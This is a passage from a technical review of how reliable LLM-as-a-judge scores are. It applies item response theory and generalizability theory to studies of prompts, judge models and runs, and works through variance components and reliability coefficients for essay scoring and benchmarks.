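Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, ran seven judges with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions: one with typos in five words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five words.

Item response theory models the probability of each answer from the properties of the person and the question. The many-facet Rasch model that separated severe graders from weak essays belongs to the same family. Choi and colleagues treat each response as the person and each version of the prompt as a question, and fit a graded response model:

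P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the quality of the response as the judge perceives it, a is how sharply this version of the prompt separates good responses from bad ones, and b is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. If a is 2 and b is 1 for a score of 4, a response with a quality of 1 has a 50% chance of scoring at least 4. If the version with typos raises b to 1.5, the chance drops to 27%. All four versions share the same θ, so the model can separate the effect of the wording from differences between responses.

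Choi and colleagues report two figures for each judge. Prompt consistency measures how much the versions differ in the spread of quality among responses with the same score. Marginal reliability is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They require a marginal reliability of at least 0.70 and write that a judge with a low value "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

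Zhu says this design comes closest to measuring the judge itself, but objects to the threshold. Marginal reliability, like other reliability coefficients, drops when the responses are similar, so a value below 0.70 need not be caused by the judge.

Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. GPT-4o had a marginal reliability of 0.92 for the relevance of summaries and 0.48 for the understandability of chat replies. All seven judges had marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on understandability, which they could only rate yes or no. It is unlikely that seven models that judge summaries well all fail to recognize an understandable sentence. More likely, the replies differed little or the two-point scale was too coarse. When the researchers replaced the three-point scales for three other chat criteria with five-point scales, marginal reliability rose to between 0.90 and 0.95, from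 values mostly between 0.70 and 0.87. They advise adjusting the scale when the value is low, which fits this explanation better than a lack of capability does.

Comparing judges on the same responses is safer, because a difference in reliability cannot come from the responses. On the helpfulness of chatbot answers, reliability was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. But θ is quality as the judge scores it, so it includes errors that the judge repeats under all four versions. On image-evaluation tasks, marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, while the judges' scores had close to zero correlation with human scores.

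The three altered prompts are also very mild. Choi and colleagues treat a full rewording as a new instrument that needs its own test. This is reasonable for a team that has settled on a prompt, but it leaves out the variation between teams. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested larger changes with ten reasoning models that classified 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or not. Detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, although accuracy seldom changed much. A KR-20 computed from one judge with one prompt does not capture any of that variation.

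## Choosing the number of prompts, models and runs

To measure how much a score depends on the judge, the prompt and the run, a researcher has to vary all three in the same study. Generalizability theory provides the statistics for this. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in a 1963 article, and in 1972 they and Harinder Nanda published the standard monograph, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the textbook that language model studies usually cite.

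Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory by source. It also replaces the true score with the universe score, a person's average over all the observations that a decision maker would accept as equally good. The review *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) points out that decision makers may accept different sets of observations, so the same scores can have several generalizability coefficients.

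### G-studies and D-studies

In a 1992 teaching module of the same name, Brennan describes an imaginary investigator who wants to measure writing skill. People are the object of measurement. Essay topics and raters are the facets. In a generalizability study, or G-study, a sample of people write on every topic and every rater scores every essay. Analysis of variance then gives a variance component for each source:

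| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | Some people write better |
| Topics | 0.06 | Some topics are harder for everyone |
| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter with everyone |
| People × topics | 0.15 | A topic suits some people better than others |
| People × raters | 0.04 | A rater favors some people's writing |
| Topics × raters | 0.00 | A rater is stricter on some topics |
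| Residual | 0.12 | Everything else |

A decision study, or D-study, uses these components to predict the reliability of other designs. Each component shrinks in proportion to the number of conditions in the average. With three topics and two raters, the errors that change the ranking of people are

0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

The generalizability coefficient, which applies to rankings, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. If the level of a score matters, as with a pass mark, differences in topic difficulty and rater strictness also count as error. They add 0.06/3 + 0.02/2 = 0.03, and the dependability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68. The two coefficients correspond to the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation.

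The D-study also shows how to allocate a fixed number of readings. With six readings per person, the generalizability coefficient is 0.59 if six raters read one essay and 0.75 if one rater reads six essays on different topics.

### A simulated example

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the method to language models as judges. The data are simulated. In the scenario, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for more time. Three models score every response from 0 to 5 with four wordings of the same rubric, five times each, which makes 7,200 scores. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the example shows how the method works but not how large the components are for real models. The object of measurement is the response, and the estimated components are:

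| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 |
| Prompts | 0.053 |
| Models | 0.077 |
| Responses × prompts | 0.052 |
| Responses × models | 0.154 |
| Prompts × models | 0.009 |
| Responses × prompts × models | 0.072 |
| Runs and residual | 0.108 |

The usual check, in which one model runs again with the same prompt, counts the model's and the prompt's peculiarities as real differences between responses:

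(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / (1.367 + 0.108) = 0.93

Kishore's median Krippendorff's alpha between runs was also 0.93. If another prompt and another model would have been just as acceptable, only the first component counts as real, and the coefficient is 1.089/1.475 = 0.74.

The denominator is the same in both cases. Only the share that counts as signal changes, and two intermediate cases follow from the same components:

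| What could have been different | Signal | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The run | 1.367 | 0.93 |
| The run and the prompt | 1.243 | 0.84 |
| The run and the model | 1.141 | 0.77 |
| The run, the prompt and the model | 1.089 | 0.74 |

Running the same configuration five times divides only the last component by five, so the error is 0.278 + 0.108/5 = 0.300 and the coefficient rises to 0.78. Even unlimited runs would stop at 0.80. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models have an error of

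0.052/2 + 0.154/2 + 0.072/4 + 0.108/4 = 0.148

which gives 1.089/1.237 = 0.88. Kishore's projections for several designs are:

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | For rankings | For levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
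| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Extra models help most here because the models disagree about which responses are better. The last row costs five times as much as the one above it and adds 0.01 to the reliability coefficient. For absolute scores on a scale of 0 to 5, the standard error of measurement is about 0.72 points with one call and 0.34 with twelve.

### Fixed or random models

These coefficients treat the models as random. If the three models are treated as fixed, their average disagreement with other models no longer counts as error. For four prompts and three models, the component 0.154/3 = 0.051 moves from the error to the signal, and the coefficient rises from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for the claim that the scores describe how these three models rate the responses.

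*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats models as fixed because researchers choose them on purpose, and prompts as random because researchers could have written others. But when it averages over several judges, it adds the differences between the judges to the error.

The 133-point drop in average essay scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would count as error only in a study that treated models as random.

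### The length bias that no coefficient detected

Kishore also built a bias into the data, making the models' scores rise more with response length than the human scores did. The models' average score over four prompts and three models still passed all the usual tests against three simulated human raters. It correlated at 0.88 with the raters' average, and its quadratic weighted kappa with single raters was 0.72. The standardized mean difference was 0.01, after Kishore had adjusted the models' scores to match the human mean. Correcting for the noise in both sets of scores raises the correlation to about 0.98.

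Kishore found the bias by regressing the difference between the models' and the humans' scores on response length. For each additional standard deviation of length (9.5 words), the models gave 0.23 points more relative to the human raters. A response 19 words longer than another therefore gained almost half a point relative to the human scores.

All twelve configurations shared the planted bias, so the G-study counted it as a real difference between responses. The response variance was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the human raters, and the bias accounts for nearly all of the difference. With the human value, the coefficient for a single configuration would be 0.69 instead of 0.74, so the bias made the scores look more reliable.

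### Human and model scores for Chinese essays

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used real data. Thirty American college students wrote two stories and two emails each for tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two trained human raters and seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table leaves out differences in task difficulty:

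| | Humans, stories | Humans, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Students × tasks | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Students × raters | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Students × tasks × raters, and residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |
| Raters | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Tasks × raters | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
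| **Coefficient, same task and new rater** | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| **Coefficient, new task and new rater** | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The first coefficient is the usual inter-rater reliability, which counts a student's success with one particular email as signal. For the models' email scores it is (0.345 + 0.433)/1.195 = 0.65. A school that wants to know how well the student writes emails in general has to count that success as error, which lowers the coefficient to 0.345/1.195 = 0.29. Emails have higher inter-rater reliability than stories for both kinds of rater, but stories are more reliable when the prompt can change, and the difference is large for the models.

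With two stories, two emails and two raters, the coefficient for the whole test was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. Most of the difference comes from the variance in the fourth row, which is more than four times as large for models as for humans. That variance combines the models' disagreements about particular texts with run-to-run noise, and the study cannot separate the two because it has only one score for each combination.

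Song and colleagues also conclude that the human raters varied more in severity than the models, which is true of averages over tasks. On a single email, the models varied more. The variance in severity is then the sum of the last two components, 0.100 for humans and 0.188 for models. The models' severity depended on the task, as in the audit of twelve judges.

Panels that mixed humans and models did better than models alone. One human and two models, for example, were more reliable than three models. But for emails, one human and one model did better than one human and two models, because adding the second model to a simple average lowers the human's weight from a half to a third. A weighted average might avoid this loss.

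The seven models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, so these coefficients apply to a model drawn at random from a very uneven group. A school that tested all seven and kept the best would probably get more reliable scores.

### Dependability that varies between essays

A single coefficient can also hide differences between kinds of responses. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, trained 24 scoring programs, pairing each of six older language models with each of four statistical methods for turning model output into a score. The programs scored two exam essays by each of 300 English learners on a scale from 0 to 15.

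The students' scores had a dependability of 0.76 when averaged over both essays and all 24 programs, but only 0.43 for a single program. The programs hardly differed in average severity, but they gave individual students different scores. The 0.43 applies if any of the 24 programs would have been equally acceptable. For rankings, the coefficient for one program is 0.44, and it rises to about 0.61 if the school always uses the same program.

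Gui then divided the essays into three groups by how unpredictable their vocabulary was. With the single essay as the object of measurement and scores averaged over all 24 programs, dependability was 0.88, 0.87 and 0.84, lowest for the most unpredictable essays. The gap between the first and third groups is small (95% interval 0.002 to 0.080), but it affects how many programs are needed. Reaching 0.80 took 12 programs in each of the first two groups and 16 in the third. The programs' average error against the examiners' marks was almost identical in all three groups, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in dependability.

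The gap between the reliability of rankings and the reliability of score levels was wider in a test on 78 candidates from the following year. The generalizability coefficient stayed at 0.77, but dependability fell from 0.76 to 0.53. The programs' average scores had shifted by 1.64 points, and the shift varied by statistical method. A school could still have used the scores to rank the new students, but it could not safely have applied the first year's pass mark.

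### When the object of measurement is an AI model

In a benchmark, the things to tell apart are the AI systems that answer the questions, and the questions and judges are facets. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score 42 systems from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, every error term that contains questions disappears, and what remains is

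variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of systems × judges)

This limit was 0.60 on MT-Bench questions. Adding questions cannot remove a single judge's own bias toward some systems, because that bias affects every question in the same way.

Anand concludes that benchmark designers should spend money on judges before questions, and estimates that a coefficient of 0.80 would take 25 judges with 30 MT-Bench questions. But adding judges also has a limit. The variance between systems was 0.044 and that of systems × questions was 0.286, so with 30 questions the coefficient could not exceed 0.044/(0.044 + 0.286/30) = 0.82, however many judges were used. Reaching 0.80 takes so many judges because it is close to this limit. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions and the same variance components, five judges would be enough.

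The choice of judges also matters. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge. With only the six current models, the limit for one judge rose from 0.60 to 0.80.

The scoring method had an even larger effect. Using MT-Bench's instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on matched material. When judges instead compared each system's answer with a fixed model's answer, the limit for one judge was 0.99, although systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

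The components also give the smallest difference between two systems that a study can detect, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For one judge and 80 MT-Bench questions, Anand puts it at 0.54 points. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand found were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17 points. If a paper claims only that one particular judge prefers the new system, the judge is treated as fixed and the threshold falls to about 0.25 points, which is still above the median. Both thresholds would be somewhat lower with MT-Bench's own instructions.

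Messing applied a similar analysis to the average rating on a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the original design.

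As with the length-biased scores, a high coefficient here is not evidence of validity. On a set of summaries, Anand raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96 by using more articles and judges, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Too few levels, and which prompts count

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel". Kishore estimates the models' severity variance at 0.077, but from only three models, and the 95% interval runs from 0.020 to 4.136. The dependability of a single configuration is 0.70 at the low end of that interval and 0.19 at the high end. The interval for the responses × models component is much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because that estimate uses 120 responses. However, that interval assumes that other models would disagree with these three about as much as the three disagree with each other.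 In the panel of nine judges, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Small samples can produce negative variance estimates, which researchers usually replace with zero. The zeros in the table for the Chinese essays may have arisen this way, so they are weak evidence that a source of error is absent.

A coefficient estimated from a few AI systems can be almost uninformative. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and got a coefficient of 0.25 for the combined safety score, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings of the prompt, since wordings are easy to write. Good models are scarcer, so researchers may have to publish wide intervals or treat the models as fixed and limit their conclusions to those models.

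The investigator has to decide which prompts belong in the study, and collecting more data will not determine that choice. Brennan gives a similar example with raters, in which the investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English, while someone else might want high-school teachers. If the prompt wordings are almost identical, the prompt component will be too small. If one wording adds a criterion, it measures something else, and the component will be too large. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects scores.

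Experts may not agree on what "equivalent" means. Kishore says researchers should vary the output format, among other features, whereas Messing requires all versions to have the same answer format. Gringras found that replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones changed AI models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most benchmarks, although the scoring method changed too. A researcher who follows Kishore would count an effect like this as error and get a lower reliability coefficient, while one who follows Messing would treat the two formats as separate instruments and get a higher coefficient for each.
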